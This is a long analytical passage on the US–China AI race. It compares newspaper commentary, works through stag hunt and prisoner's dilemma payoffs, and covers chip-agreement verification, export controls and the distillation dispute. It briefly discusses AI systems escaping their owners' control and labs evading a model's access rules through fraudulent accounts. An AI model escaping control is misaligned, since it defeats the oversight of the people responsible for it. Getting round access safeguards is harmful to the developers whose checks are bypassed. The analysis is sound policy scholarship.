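*In the AI era, US-China competition hinges on who can adapt faster* (Vicenzino, 2026), published eight days before Zhou's report, gave a different account of how a country loses. Marco Vicenzino, a specialist in geopolitical risk, argues that each technological revolution has rewarded a different strength, such as manufacturing capacity in the Industrial Revolution and the ability to adapt in the AI era. Breakthroughs that once took decades to spread now take years, so governments have less time to notice and correct a failing strategy. In his view, the advantage goes to the country that learns fastest, even if another has more resources.

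Writing days before the 250th anniversary of American independence, Vicenzino disputes a common forecast of American decline and Chinese ascent. He argues that great powers weaken when their ambitions abroad keep growing and their institutions at home can't keep up, not necessarily because a stronger rival defeats them. He still describes a competition between two countries, but no single contest decides it, and a country that falls behind can reform and recover. Huang's proposals would count as reform in Vicenzino's sense, but the two writers disagree about whether a country gets a second chance.

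Vicenzino leaves catastrophic risk out of his account of the contest, though his point about time could easily have led him to it. If governments have fewer months to correct a bad industrial policy, they also have fewer months to respond to a model that behaves dangerously.

On 8 July, the same day as Huang's original article, the newspaper ran a contrasting column, *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, in which Jeffrey Wu (2026) suggested that the answer may not matter. Wu argued that China is offering models cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption, rather than fighting American control of the frontier, and that this thins the profit margins on premium AI. If Wu is right, Huang's commercial fear is much weaker, because American companies would have less revenue to turn into a permanent lead. Wu's argument doesn't answer the other fear, that the best model will speed up its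 owner's research, because a good-enough model wouldn't protect China from that.

Other contributors objected to describing AI as a race between two countries. In *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, Wong warned in May 2025 against a story centred on the United States and China. He later developed a related argument with Boris Babic in Fortune (2026), using the stag hunt, a model from game theory in which players do best by cooperating. The economist Andrew Sheng, a fellow of the Asia Global Institute in Hong Kong, published *Who will win the AI contest of the century?* in June 2025. According to the institute's summary of the column, Sheng (2025) argued that the real contest involves every nation and that those slow to adopt AI risk being pushed to the margins. He shares some of Huang's anxiety about falling behind but applies it to poorer countries. He thinks they could avoid dependence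 on the dominant platforms by using open systems suited to local needs.

### The editors and Alex Lo

In its editorial of 28 July 2026, the South China Morning Post gives its own view, which is closer to Wu's than to Huang's. It writes that China is catching up faster than previous estimates suggested, that Chinese models cost a fraction of what American companies charge, and that open release lets users adapt them freely. It concedes that the most advanced American models remain ahead. After praising Alibaba's new model, the editorial discloses that "Alibaba owns this newspaper", which readers need to know to judge its other claims.

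Treasury Secretary Bessent accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property and threatened investigation and sanctions. The editors call such accusations unfounded and treat them as a sign that Washington is afraid, but they present no evidence about what the companies did, and the accusations could be true even if Washington is afraid. The paper's owner was also one of the companies with the most to lose from sanctions on Chinese AI, so this is the least reliable part of the editorial.

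The editorial warns that uneven development could create a "new historical injustice" for poorer countries, but it never mentions extinction or loss of control. The editors come closest when they repeat Xi's wish to keep AI "secure and controllable" and say that China must act responsibly whatever the United States does. They expect cheap Chinese models to help poorer countries as cheap Chinese 5G networks did, and they end with what Hong Kong could gain as a centre for selling AI and a base for mainland firms expanding overseas. They criticise American conduct in the "AI race" but don't object to the phrase or to the idea of a race.

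Alex Lo, a columnist at the paper since 2012, was more concerned with who benefits. *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version* (Lo, 2026), a "My Take" column of 7 June 2026, contrasted the two countries. Lo wrote that Chinese officials and employers had shown a sense of responsibility towards workers, while American technology bosses would take AI anywhere as long as they ended up ahead. Lo's account of the United States began with students booing graduation speakers who praised AI and a Gallup poll showing that young Americans had become angrier and more anxious about it. American technology companies had announced more than 123,000 job cuts so far that year, over 65% more than in the same period of 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen 13% since 2022.

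These figures support Lo's description of American discontent better than they support the comparison with China. The totals don't separate companies that may have cut staff because AI does their work from those that may have needed the money for data centers. To judge whether Chinese employers behave better, a reader would also need comparable figures for young Chinese workers. Lo's thesis is about jobs and the power of a few rich men and doesn't address catastrophic risk.

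### The guests who put catastrophe first

Apart from Barten's, the clearest warning about catastrophe came from another European, Thomas Greminger, executive director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The newspaper co-published his essay, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, on 1 August 2026, four days after the editorial on China's unstoppable models. Greminger (2026) responds to Trump's statement to reporters in July that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period". Greminger grants that such talk may be politically useful but finds it worrying given the technology's extreme risks, and he wants the two countries to become allies against them.

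| Writer | Where the writer works | Main danger | Remedy | Place of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barten | Netherlands | Loss of control; war over AGI | Conditional treaty | Main concern |
| Lo | Staff of the Hong Kong paper | Lost jobs; unaccountable executives | Social responsibility | Absent from the thesis |
| Vicenzino | Not given in the byline | Institutions that can't keep up | Faster adaptation | Absent from the central argument |
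| Huang Ping, reported by Zhou | Mainland (Shenzhen) | Lost sovereignty and security | Open source; research led by companies | Absent from the reported dangers |
| South China Morning Post editors | Hong Kong | US sanctions; uneven development | Open source; a larger role for Hong Kong | Absent |
| Greminger | Geneva | AI catastrophe | US–China alliance against it | Main concern |

Fu Ying, writing from Beijing, falls between these groups because she used loss of control as a supporting point. Two other guest articles from the same summer had different subjects, according to their summary lines. In *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling*, Tong (2026) was concerned with American "weaponisation" of AI models and wanted Hong Kong to bridge the two countries' systems. In *The West is debating AI's future with half the world absent*, Allen Huang and Frederik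 Anseel (2026) complained that Western discussion of AI ignores China, where the same experiment is running faster and on a larger scale.

The two writers in this group who put catastrophe first both work in Europe, for organisations concerned with extreme risk or international security. The topics of the week probably explain part of the pattern, since an editorial writer in Hong Kong would naturally respond to the impressive Chinese models and new American threats of July 2026. Advocates such as Barten also have a reason to approach this newspaper, because they want one that both Chinese and Western specialists read. The editors printed the warnings, but in the editorial and the staff column, where the newspaper's own staff chose the subject, they worried about sanctions, unequal development and jobs.

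## Boris Babic and Brian Wong's stag hunt argument, January 2026

In May 2025, Brian Wong warned readers of the *South China Morning Post* against treating AI as a story about two powers. Babic and Wong (2026) use game theory to criticize that view in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, which the American business magazine Fortune published on 3 January 2026. They call the "AI race" a misnomer and argue that the United States and China would both gain more by cooperating. Two weeks later, Fortune China published a Chinese version, Babic's *各国须跳出将AI视为一场竞赛的思维,打破零和博弈僵局* (2026). Its headline also includes a call for countries to break a zero-sum deadlock.

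Wong is an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. Fortune describes Babic as an associate professor of data science, philosophy and law there. The university's page, HKU Musketeers Foundation Institute of Data Science's *Prof Boris Babic*, lists his post more precisely as one in philosophy, with a courtesy appointment in law and membership of the data science institute.

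### The American arguments they answered

The article starts with Trump's announcement in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to China, with a 25% fee on all sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren and others accused Trump of selling out national security. Babic and Wong treat that reaction as typical of zero-sum thinking, in which whatever China gains, America loses. They find the same thinking in Dario Amodei's support for export controls, in the work of Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, and in Trump's July 2025 promise to win the race. The H200 decision fits their case fairly well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing.

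Babic and Wong oppose restricting chip sales because trade gives American households better access to electronics at lower prices, and because the world's dependence on American technology gives the United States leverage. They don't explain how selling data-center processors to China would make anything cheaper for American households. The leverage argument is stronger, but it is out of place in an article against competitive thinking because it treats other countries' dependence as an American advantage. A Chinese reader who cares about technological sovereignty might take it as a reason not to buy the chips.

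Amodei's argument is also harder to answer than Babic and Wong's summary suggests. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei argued that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI. If China could get them, Amodei feared that it would put more talent and money into military uses and take the lead itself. A footnote adds that the aim is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share the benefits in science and medicine. Amodei had therefore already accepted that countries can share much of what AI offers. The disagreement is over military power, which Babic and Wong hardly discuss.

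Babic and Wong also misreport Miller. They quote him as saying that chip controls, "such as the prohibition on the sale to China" of Nvidia's H100, slowed China's chipmaking. In the original, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Miller attributes the slowdown to limits on chipmaking tools and says that limits on AI chips did not stop Chinese laboratories from producing competitive models.

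### From the game of chicken to the stag hunt

Babic and Wong begin their main argument with two terms from economics. A resource is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can easily keep others from using it. They say a race typically involves a resource that is rivalrous but not excludable, so each side wants to get to it first.

Their example is the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Game theorists call this chicken. It has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other keeps going. These are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

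Babic and Wong argue that AI models have the opposite properties. OpenAI could shut out Chinese users, so access is excludable. But anyone can run DeepSeek's open models without taking them away from somebody else, so their use isn't strictly rivalrous. They say some economists call such a situation a stag hunt, after a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds everyone well. Any of them can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase rabbits goes hungry. Both hunting the stag together and all chasing rabbits are stable outcomes, but the first is better for everyone.

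The argument has a gap here. Whether a game is a stag hunt depends on the order of its payoffs, and being able to share a resource doesn't settle that order. The United States and China can both run the same DeepSeek model, and each may still want to be the only country with a much better one. Chicken is also a poor model of what American advocates of racing believe. In chicken, a driver who knows that the other won't swerve does best to swerve, but the advocates say that if China races, America must race harder. They usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind.

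### A worked example

Babic and Wong give no numbers, so the payoffs here are illustrative. Suppose each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell shows what a country gets for its own choice, and higher numbers are better.

| A country's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt. A country that knows the other will cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by racing. If it knows the other will race, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by cooperating.

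In practice, each government has to estimate the chance *p* that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Cooperating is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* must exceed 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from cooperating and 2.6 from racing, so it will race, even though it would prefer that both cooperate and thinks the other side probably will.

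Changing one number turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a country that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 4. Trust doesn't solve this, because even a country that is certain its rival will cooperate gets 5 by racing and only 4 by cooperating.

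Babic and Wong's argument depends on the AI race being a stag hunt, while their opponents' depends on it being a prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ only in how much a country gains by racing while the other holds back.

### Which payoffs are true

Anyone who believes the winner gets a decisive advantage will consider that gain large. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two people who believe this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a country months behind on AGI could stay behind permanently, which would make the temptation to break a treaty too great. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that AI allows no equivalent of nuclear deterrence, because a country that loses the race can't build its own system in time to retaliate.

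Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the premise, arguing that AI has no finish line and that rivals copy advances, just as the Soviet Union ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. It says the gap between American and Chinese frontier models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while chip controls were tightening. If leads are this short, a country gains little more from racing alone than from racing against a rival. But an intelligence explosion could still turn a short lead into a lasting one.

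A second belief, that nobody could control the winning system, lowers the gain from racing because the winner would be harmed too. The LessWrong post gives the probability at which this changes the game. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the loss from an uncontrolled AI, and zero the value of neither side building it. A country that builds alone expects a net loss once the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), and the prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad.

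Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result for RAND, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and acceleration by either one imposes a catastrophic cost on both. Suppose arriving first is worth 10 more than arriving second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The gain from accelerating is then 2. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 2, but cooperation can be stable if it is above 2.

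Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that an AI able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. They think only a very rapid jump in capability could give such an advantage, and a rapid jump leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive military advantage should therefore take the risk of losing control of it more seriously.

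The risk of a shared catastrophe gives both governments a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't make cooperation easy, because it also makes misplaced trust more harmful. If, in the second game, racing by one country or both carries a one-in-ten chance of an uncontrolled AI that leaves each country with −10, then racing alone is worth 3.5 on average. That is less than the 4 from cooperating together, so the game is a stag hunt again. But a country that holds back while the other races expects −1, because it suffers from its rival's accident, while each country expects 0.8 if both race. Cooperating is the better choice only when *p* is above about 78%, up from 2/3 in the original example.

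### The dangers Babic and Wong count

Babic and Wong say that a breakdown in communication could lead one side to overestimate the other's threat and start a spiral of escalation, or could lead to reckless use of AI in conflicts. They then list AI manipulation, deception and coercion, and the loss of jobs as problems that both countries share. The article does not list extinction or loss of control among the dangers. Nothing in it suggests that "deception" refers to AI systems misleading their own developers, though the word could cover that. Babic and Wong also cite the gains from developing AI commercially for the wider public.

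Some of these dangers do harm the winner. A war that began with a misjudgement could hurt both countries badly, and Rendall and colleagues list war as one of the three main risks of a race, along with losing the race and losing control of the AI. But Babic and Wong mention escalation in half a sentence and don't say how bad or how likely it is. Job losses add little support to their argument, since a country could expect them even if it raced and won. Babic and Wong therefore leave out the consideration that would most weaken the case for a decisive advantage.

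Ten months earlier, another philosopher at their university had co-written an argument with much higher stakes. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) compares the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles from it, might sensibly run, but two runners side by side at the start should agree to call the race off. On this view, DeepSeek's success is a reason for America to race less, because it makes losing more likely.

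Goldstein and Salib accept their opponents' belief that the winner may dominate permanently, but argue for cooperation anyway. This makes their article more persuasive to someone like Amodei. It also gives them a harder problem, because each side would still be tempted to agree to stop and then keep racing. To solve this, they propose a jointly run frontier laboratory, with enough openness about other projects for both governments to know that nobody has a better model.

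### Checking whether the other side cooperates

Unlike hunters in a field, who can see whether a companion has gone after a rabbit, governments can't easily see what a rival is training in a data center. Babic and Wong don't say how governments would find out. They call for trust, transparency and multilateral institutions that can settle disputes. This may be enough for some of what they want, because each country can observe chip sales and open model releases, and can respond if they stop. It may not be enough for an agreement to hold back on the most capable systems, because the most important violations would be secret.

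In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs determine how reliable inspections must be. Suppose a country gets 4 if it stays honest, 5 if it cheats unnoticed, and 2 if the other country finds out and goes back to racing. Honesty is the better choice if the chance of detection is above 1/3. If cheating unnoticed is worth 20 instead, the chance must be above 8/9. People who disagree about the value of a secret win will therefore disagree about whether the same inspections are adequate.

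Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic. In a stag hunt neither side wants to cheat for its own sake, so inspections only have to reassure each government about the other, and they needn't be perfect. But they emphasise that inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see military secrets. They think governments could limit this risk by keeping large training projects away from the computers that run military AI.

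A more practical question is how well inspectors could find hidden chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into monitoring known data centers, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They consider the first two manageable, since a few companies make almost all the advanced chips and inspectors could, in the worst case, cut a building's power. (Barten also wrote the treaty proposal that the *South China Morning Post* ran in May 2025.) The search for undeclared chips would fail first. Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which was looking only for large sites, has located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced many more to their owners,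 but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner.

As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and more of the sites that could train one will be too small for satellites to detect. Developers can also spread one training project over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accepts that this makes inspections harder, but notes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still work. These studies suggest that an agreement would be easier to verify now than in a few years, which Babic and Wong could have used to argue for urgency. None of the studies shows that an agreement is impossible.

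### More than two players and more than one round

The stag hunt in the article has two players, the United States and China. Yet the article's examples include a president who allowed chip sales, a senator who objected and a company head who had campaigned for controls. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) distinguishes races between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states. A promise from Washington doesn't end a race between companies unless the government can also restrain its companies.

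Cooperation in a stag hunt is harder with more players. If five developers must all hold back, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all five will is 59%. That is below the 2/3 needed in the first example. Babic and Wong look beyond the two powers to Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India, but they see these countries as a source of bargaining power and don't consider that one of them could spoil an agreement.

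They also describe a single choice, whereas governments make AI policy repeatedly. Repetition often helps cooperation, because a country that cheats can expect to be punished later. But repetition can also hide a danger that builds up slowly. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development pays better in every round, even when both players choose it. But over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so safety is better for both once the total risk passes about 13%.

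Abraham and colleagues add that AGI would end the game. In their repeated version, countries gain smaller benefits from ordinary AI in each round until one develops AGI, after which the threat of future punishment no longer deters anyone. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. A government that expects AGI next year has much less reason to protect its reputation than one that expects it in twenty years.

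## Replies to chip controls and copying accusations, 2025–2026

Babic and Wong defended chip sales partly because other countries' dependence on American technology gives Washington leverage. Writers in China's state-affiliated media saw that dependence as the problem. Between July 2025 and September 2026 they answered three American moves: the decisions to let Nvidia sell restricted chips to China again, a policy paper by Anthropic, and accusations that Chinese laboratories had copied American models.

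These writers commonly complain of containment, but they use the word to make several different claims. Some say the controls don't work, or that they make China more self-reliant. Others say the controls harm China unjustly, that they prevent cooperation on safety, or that safety is only an excuse for them. One article may make several of these claims, although each needs different evidence and some are hard to reconcile.

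### The H20 and H200 reversals

In April 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The H20 is useful for inference, which means running a trained model. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* explains that supporters of the controls saw inference as the last hardware chokepoint, because AI systems that reason or act as agents depend on it. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license H20 sales after all. According to S&P Global, American lawmakers asked Trump to reconsider.

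Meng, Xu-Pan and Wang (2025), in *Beware of the US "chip card"*, told *China Daily* readers not to mistake the approval for a full change of policy. They cited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had said he wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on US technology, and Bessent, who had called the controls a "negotiating chip" in trade talks. These statements are good evidence that security was not the only purpose of the controls. They don't show that there was no security risk, since a government may trade away a real protection for something it wants more.

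China's commerce ministry denied any such trade. It said that Washington had approved the H20 exports on its own initiative, not as part of the deal the two governments had reached in London (Wang, 2025, *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*). Bargaining for the chip would have meant admitting that China needed it. Asia Times described brief applause in China, followed by worry that Chinese firms would rely too heavily on foreign chips.

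Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% fee also fits the description of chips as bargaining cards. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai Cuihong says that the second Trump administration leaves more to executive discretion and is more openly transactional than Biden's. A Chinese company planning a data center therefore can't know whether it will be able to buy the same chips in three years, which gives it a reason to choose Chinese chips even when better American ones are on sale.

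### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) came out on 14 May, during Trump's visit to China. Congress was then debating chip licences and access to overseas computing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The paper describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the second, Washington leaves the gaps open or loosens the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China quickly puts them to use in its economy and army, and its companies sell cheap models and data centres to much of the world.

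In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months", so the first future would mean a much larger lead. It asked for action against chip smuggling, overseas data centers and gaps in equipment controls, for penalties on distillation, and for more exports of American AI. Its main reason was that powerful AI could automate repression that now requires human enforcers, and could strengthen China's army and hackers. It also said a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts but thought they would go best if the United States had a large lead. It objected to the word "race" because there is no finish line, although a plan to lock in a lead affects the country behind in much the same way as a race.

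*Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, published two signed replies. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, said in only three sentences that Anthropic was protecting its business and that true high-tech companies despise such conduct. Ten days later, Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, argued that Anthropic wanted to belittle its Chinese rivals, weaken them and win markets abroad. They traced these aims to Anthropic's prices. According to an analysis they cited, generating 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that companies charge for) costs two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's.

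The commercial motive is plausible, since restrictions on DeepSeek would help Anthropic, which charges far more. But a policy can be right even if it is profitable, and Liang and Hu expressly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals. They never discuss repression, cyberattacks or safety testing. State-affiliated newspapers also quote interested parties when it suits them. *Nvidia to resume sale of H20 chips to China* (Ma, 2025), in *China Daily*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered the controls "a failure". Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%.

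The American political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a more searching criticism in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He notes that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but the date had now moved to 2028. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, so a short lead in models may matter less than Anthropic thinks. This argument is less convincing if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Ding answers that three OpenAI engineers had to reorganise their work considerably when AI wrote all their code, and he infers that whole economies and armies would take much longer to adjust.

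Amodei asked for further restrictions on China in September 2026, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) again attributed the request to business motives.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A laboratory sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. It can also have the stronger model write out its reasoning step by step, or grade its own model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

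In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, Anthropic (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made a similar accusation in a White House memo. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published on 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

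China's commerce ministry replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures. Cai's research centre at Fudan University, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, had published the fullest version of this argument in May. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) noted that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had built models from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books.

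The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair, particularly over the books. But the ministry and the Fudan centre defend distillation in general, which Anthropic and the American agencies also call legitimate. The Americans object to the fake accounts and the evasion of access rules, which the replies hardly address. The Fudan centre also cites the American company Cursor, which built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That example doesn't fit because Moonshot had published the model's parameters, so Cursor had no need to extract anything through hidden accounts.

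A different defence appeared in the *Global Times*, where Chen and Li (2026) wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. Anthropic's announcement had at least described its methods, which included matching internet addresses, shared payment details and the public profiles of laboratory staff. It did not include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

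Liang and Hu (2026), in *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd*, also dispute how much copying explains. They point to DeepSeek's published research, including a paper in *Nature* on its R1 model. They date that paper to September 2024, which can't be right, because R1 was released four months later. A published method can show that a laboratory didn't need to copy, but not which data it used. Still, Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude was not DeepSeek's main source. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, or less than 1%, while MiniMax accounted for over 13 million. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's strategy must therefore rest mainly on DeepSeek's use of other American models, or on evidence that Anthropic didn't publish.

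### Have the controls failed?

Cai says that years of chip restrictions have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the global frontier, but notes that Kimi K3's developers admit it lags behind the best American models. Estimates of the remaining gap vary. Michigan Public (April 2026) carried a report that Stanford University's AI institute considered the gap "effectively closed". Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The most recent figure comes from Sebastian Raschka's comparison of benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

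| Date | Source | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Stanford, reported by Michigan Public | "Effectively closed" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Six to seven months over open-weight models in cybersecurity |
| December 2026 | Raschka | About three months over the best Chinese open-weight model |
| 2028 (projection) | Anthropic | 12–24 months with tighter controls; a few months without |

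If the controls were meant to keep Chinese models a year or more behind, they had not done so by the end of 2026. Defenders answer that the controls work on chips and that Chinese laboratories get around them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also says executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the shortage of computing power a main constraint. Asia Times quotes John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, as saying that the laboratories copy American models because they don't have enough chips to develop their own. Just Security likewise argues that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent gains in efficiency.

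This defence is reasonable but hard to refute, because its supporters can take a widening gap as evidence that the controls are working and a narrowing one as a reason to tighten them. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips may provide a test. Anthropic had described overseas data centres as one of the main ways around the controls, so enforcing the rule should slow Chinese progress over the next year or two. If enforcement doesn't slow it, the critics' case will be much stronger.

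The gap between the best models also doesn't reflect the full effect of chip controls, because companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. A Chinese company could match an American model on a benchmark and still be unable to run it for as many people. Chen and Li offer some evidence against this, reporting that Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use for 19 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter is only one channel, and other firms can host open-weight models, so high use doesn't show that China has enough chips of its own.

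### Failure, harm and self-reliance

Liang and Hu end their article on distillation by saying that the United States cannot contain or suppress Chinese innovation. If that is true, American policy can't be doing China's AI industry much harm, because grave harm would mean the policy was working to some extent.

Cai argues that American pressure first raises costs, then pushes companies towards substitutes, and may eventually change the whole technology system. This could lead to a leap in capability, but only after a long process, and Cai doubts that it is automatic. If Chinese companies duplicate one another's work or settle for poor substitutes, the pressure could entrench the gap. Cai's argument is more careful than the common claim that sanctions always make China stronger, and it explains how the controls could hurt companies now without stopping them later.

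Trying to hold back another country may also be wrong even when it doesn't work, so the controls could be both unjust and ineffective. Anthropic has a similar problem in reverse, because it calls the controls "incredibly successful" but says Chinese laboratories are close enough that Washington urgently needs tighter ones.

Defenders of the controls point out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chip self-reliance before the controls began. Anthropic mentions the Made in China 2025 plan and a state investment fund for chips, and it quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow domestic development. But the controls may still have changed demand, because a Chinese chipmaker wins customers more easily when they can't count on buying from Nvidia, and selling to more customers helps it improve. Ding therefore regards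 faster Chinese independence in chips as a real drawback of the controls. That drawback grows if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, though someone who expects the decisive period to end in 2028 can ignore it.

Whether any harm from chip controls is unjust depends partly on the military danger. Anthropic says that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The Cairo Review essay says that China's leading developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, and that American policymakers almost never acknowledge the benefits of AI for health care and climate science in China. Both can be accurate, since an army can use a civilian company's model, especially one that is free to download. In that case, chip controls harm hospitals and app developers along with the army, and defenders of the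 controls need to show that the military gain justifies that harm. Liang and Hu could have made this argument against Anthropic, but they discussed only its prices.

### Open-weight models and Pax Silica

The Fudan centre's essay on distillation ends by describing China and other countries of the global South as building more self-reliant systems of computing power, data and models, so that technical autonomy can protect them from uncertainty abroad. Open-weight models fit this aim because a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. Recent American conduct has strengthened the argument. Chen and Li cite a *Financial Times* report that the US government had used export controls to temporarily cut foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

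For China, open-weight models solve only part of the problem, because a country can have excellent models and still depend on foreign chips to train them. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Cai accepts that advanced chips are China's most conspicuous bottleneck, and says the bottleneck extends to manufacturing, memory, packaging and the software that makes chips usable. Cai also thinks Washington most fears a change in the competition itself. China has been chasing closed American models, but if enough developers around the world build on open ones, the United States will have less control over the terms of competition.

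In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, which brings friendly governments together to secure what the AI industry needs, from minerals to chips, without relying on China. Neither the Fudan centre nor the *Science and Technology Daily* writers mention it in their articles, but the charge of containment can also be applied to this wider coalition. China can look for other suppliers when one country imposes restrictions, whereas a coalition could cut off many of them at once. It could also determine which technology its members buy.

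Cai, who doesn't name Pax Silica either, says that coordination with allies and the technology choices of other countries have been important parts of American policy since Biden. Cai thinks China should respond by giving countries such as France and Japan another option, without trying to make them depend on China instead of the United States. Those countries may be wary of the offer because China has chokepoints of its own. Cai lists China's strength in rare earths as a possible constraint on the American AI industry, and the Cairo Review essay reports that by May 2025 Beijing had answered American controls with bans on critical minerals. A government that joins a supply-chain group may be protecting its own sovereignty against China.

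### Safety cooperation and the charge of pretext

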